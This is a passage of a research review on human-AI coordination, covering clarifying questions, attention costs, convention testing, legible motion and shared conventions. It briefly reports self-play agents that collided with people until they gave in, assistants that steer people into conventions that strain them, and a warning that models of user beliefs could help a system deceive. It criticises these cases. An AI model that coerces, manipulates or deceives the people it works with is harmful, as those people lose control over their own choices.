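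Telling a model to ask does not ensure that it asks well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Their training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a second, fixed model gives to the correct answer. It also rewards asking when the query is ambiguous and penalises asking when it is not. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies programming tasks, adds that users must be able to answer the questions. Someone reporting a bug may know what they expected to happen but not which part of the code is responsible. In that paper's tests, performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions.

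### How questions affect the person who answers

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) scores a session as R − λA, where R is the task reward, A is the total demand on the user's attention, and λ is the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of that demand. Low-value questions add more to A. People may object to an interruption even when its content is useful. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten people who tried an AI helper in a game complained that it interrupted them. Several of them liked its explanations when they had asked for help.

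This formula leaves out that a question can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received one sound reply and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant could ask whether the person wanted to install the smart lock themselves, then give a flawed reply that respected their answer but missed the requirement to have the lock working within a week.

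People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the replies and more often accepted them unchanged, including the flawed ones. They were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered than in other parts. Higher satisfaction with an assistant that asks questions, such as Wu and colleagues measured with CollabLLM, is therefore weak evidence that its answers are right.

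### Testing whether the human can adapt

Asking may be impossible in a fast game, and it may be pointless if the human cannot describe their own habits. In those cases, the assistant can test the human through its actions. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) compares this to two strangers trying a few languages to find one that suits them both.

Most assistants trained with varied partners only learn to follow, because each partner in training sticks to one convention. ConventionPlay adds partners that can adapt within limits:

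1. It trains a set of agents through self-play, pairs them with one another, and sorts them into conventions according to who works well with whom.
2. It trains a second set of agents, each of which can adapt to several of these conventions but not all of them.
3. It trains the assistant with both sets. The assistant has a memory but isn't told which kind of partner it has.

The assistant learns to try a more valuable convention for a few steps and to give up if the partner does not follow. As a simplified example, suppose two players each choose an action in 20 rounds. They score 0.6 points for matching on the partner's usual action, 1 point for matching on a better one and nothing for a mismatch. Following the partner from the start earns 12 points. If the assistant instead tries the better action for four rounds without a match, it ends with 16 points if the partner then switches and 9.6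 if the assistant has to return to the usual action. Testing is worthwhile if the chance that the partner switches is above 37.5 percent. Over 100 rounds, that threshold falls to about 6 percent, so testing makes more sense in a long partnership.

In three games where some conventions gave higher rewards than others, Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10 to 50 percent with adaptive partners and losses of 0 to 5 percent with fixed ones. With a fixed partner using the least valuable convention, their assistant kept testing for three to six steps, while most alternatives adopted that convention within three.

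Some individual results fall outside those ranges. In a manufacturing game, the better version of ConventionPlay scored 54 with adaptive partners, and the best alternative scored 14. The alternatives often got stuck because each player waited for the other to commit. In another version of the same game, ConventionPlay scored 74 with fixed partners, below the best alternative's 81.

The assistant's partners in the experiments were all programs. One copied the assistant's action whenever it was in the program's repertoire, which makes that program ideal to test. A person might think the assistant's action was a mistake, or might notice the test and find it irritating.

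### When does steering become imposing?

An assistant that steers people towards a better convention can save them effort, but its training counts only the task reward. Someone who speaks fluent French and halting English may manage a conversation in English if their partner insists. If that partner were a program that scored slightly better in English, the conversation would count as a success, because the score does not include the strain on the person.

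The self-play agents in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen also got their way, by colliding with people until the people gave in. The result could count as a convention in Lewis's sense, because once the person has given in, both partners expect the arrangement to continue and prefer to keep to it. The stability of an arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the human wanted it.

Steering seems more like help when the person can tell that the assistant is proposing a change, can easily refuse it, and would benefit from it by their own standards. An assistant that tests a convention for four steps and then gives way partly meets the second condition, but refusing becomes burdensome if it repeats the test every day.

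In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Collaborative Tasks* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa model the human's willingness to change. In their main example, a person and a robot carry a table through a door and can turn it in either of two ways, one of which is better for the task. The robot doesn't know how adaptable the person is, meaning roughly how likely they are to switch to the robot's way after the two have disagreed. It updates its estimate of this as they work. If the person seems adaptable, the robot holds out for the better way. Otherwise it gives in, because insisting could lose the person's trust.

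In experiments with people, this made teams more effective than they were with a robot that only adapted to the human, and people's trust in the robot held up. But the robot still decides which way is better. If someone has a good reason for their choice, such as a sore shoulder, the model can treat that choice only as reluctance to adapt.

### Making the assistant's plan readable

An assistant can also let the human do more of the adapting by showing what it intends to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which is what an observer would expect if they knew the goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer work out the goal quickly. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together, and an observer initially thinks either cup is equally likely to be the goal. The observer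 expects the arm to start straight ahead with probability 0.5 if the goal is the right cup and 0.4 if it is the left, so seeing that start would make them only 56 percent sure of the right cup. They expect a start that swings out to the right with probability 0.3 for the right cup and 0.05 for the left, so seeing it would make them 86 percent sure. The less expected movement is more informative, provided that the robot's model of how the observer interprets it is accurate.

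*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a similar idea with people in a grid world. In its opening example, a person and an AI system must fetch a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. If the AI assumes the person will take the nearby hydrant whatever the AI does, it goes for the distant extinguisher, and the job takes 12 steps. If it heads for the hydrant instead, a person who notices can fetch the extinguisher, and the job takes 9 steps.

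The researchers assume that people infer the AI's goal from its moves with the same kind of Bayesian update that an assistant uses to infer a human's type. They also assume that people expect the AI to move as a person would, so they trained a model to imitate the moves of 152 people. It predicted 79 percent of other people's moves, compared with 45 percent for a model in which everyone takes the shortest path.

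The researchers then showed 300 people short sequences of an AI's moves and asked which of two goals the AI was pursuing. With ordinary AI policies, people were right 55 to 60 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. When training had rewarded the AI for moves that let the belief model infer its goal, people were right more than 70 percent of the time.

In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AI partners. The two players could not communicate, and they scored only if both reached the same type of goal without colliding. People did best with the partner trained on a simulated human who infers the AI's goal and responds to it. That partner significantly outperformed both one trained on a clone that ignores the AI's intentions (p < 0.0001) and Fictitious Co-Play.

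The new assistant did better than the one trained on the clone when simulated humans inferred its goal, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.66. When they did not infer it, the new assistant did worse, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.63. Yu and colleagues also warn that a model of what users believe could help a system deceive them.

When partners can send each other messages, they can state what they want. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, used a game in which two players take turns moving one token through a maze. Each player sees different walls and can mark several squares they want the other to visit next. The agent adds a bonus to those squares when it plans, so it can still refuse an unhelpful request. In a study with people, its success rate was 5.56 percent higher than that of an agent that used only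 the next requested step, and participants found it less frustrating.

### Actions that explain themselves

An action can also reveal a new plan if it would make no sense under the usual one. The finesse in Hanabi works this way, and *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* gives a simpler example. Alice stands on a balcony and can see whether Bob's lever will open a trampoline below her or release a tiger, but Bob can't. Normally she stays put and he leaves the lever alone. If she jumps, he can infer that the lever opens a trampoline, because jumping would otherwise be senseless, so he pulls it. One common training method found this solution in 2 of 20 runs, and another found it in none of 24.

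The paper defines such a move by three conditions. The pair of actions must give a better expected result than the blueprint, the first action must be very unlikely under the blueprint, and the partner must be able to choose the response using only that action and what both players know. A search method built on this definition made 29 finesses in 100 three-player Hanabi games, while SPARTA made 3. The method raised the average score from 17.8 to 23.5.

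All the players in these tests were programs that started from the same blueprint and used the same formula to work out the response. They needed this shared background to understand the move without an explanation. An assistant that tries this with a person has to know what that person considers normal.

Even people do not always understand such moves at once. The paper quotes an emergency call in which a woman says she wants to order a pizza. The dispatcher first tells her she has the wrong number. When she persists, he guesses that she cannot speak freely and checks by asking whether "the other guy" is still there, which she can answer without giving herself away.

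### Conventions that people build together

Outside games, people often establish conventions just by talking. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) studied 151 pairs who had to identify abstract shapes for each other. In such tasks, someone may begin with "a dog smiling and looking left with its tail pointed up" and later say only "happy dog". Over five rounds, the pairs became faster and more accurate and used fewer words. These gains occurred mainly for shapes that kept coming back, so general practice does not explain them.

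The pairs' descriptions of similar shapes they had never discussed also grew slightly more alike, so partners may come to share a way of seeing the shapes as well as names for them. The evidence on whether repeated discussion strengthened this effect was mixed.

These conventions avoid much of the trouble with those the assistant merely attributes to the human, because both partners help form them, the listener's choices show at once whether a name has worked, and either partner can go back to a longer description. Language models have not usually formed such conventions on their own. According to *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), earlier studies, which predate the current models, found that models kept their messages about the same length throughout repeated games.

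The paper then describes a model trained for both successful communication and short messages. When it described photographs to human listeners, its messages became 41 percent shorter over a game, and its success rate rose by 16 percent. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) notes that most earlier systems of this kind had learned to adapt their language for only one task.

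A model that learns to shorten its messages must also keep track of which user it is talking to. Ji and colleagues point out that speakers do not necessarily use the same short name with a new partner. A new user who hears "happy dog" from an assistant may not know which shape it means.
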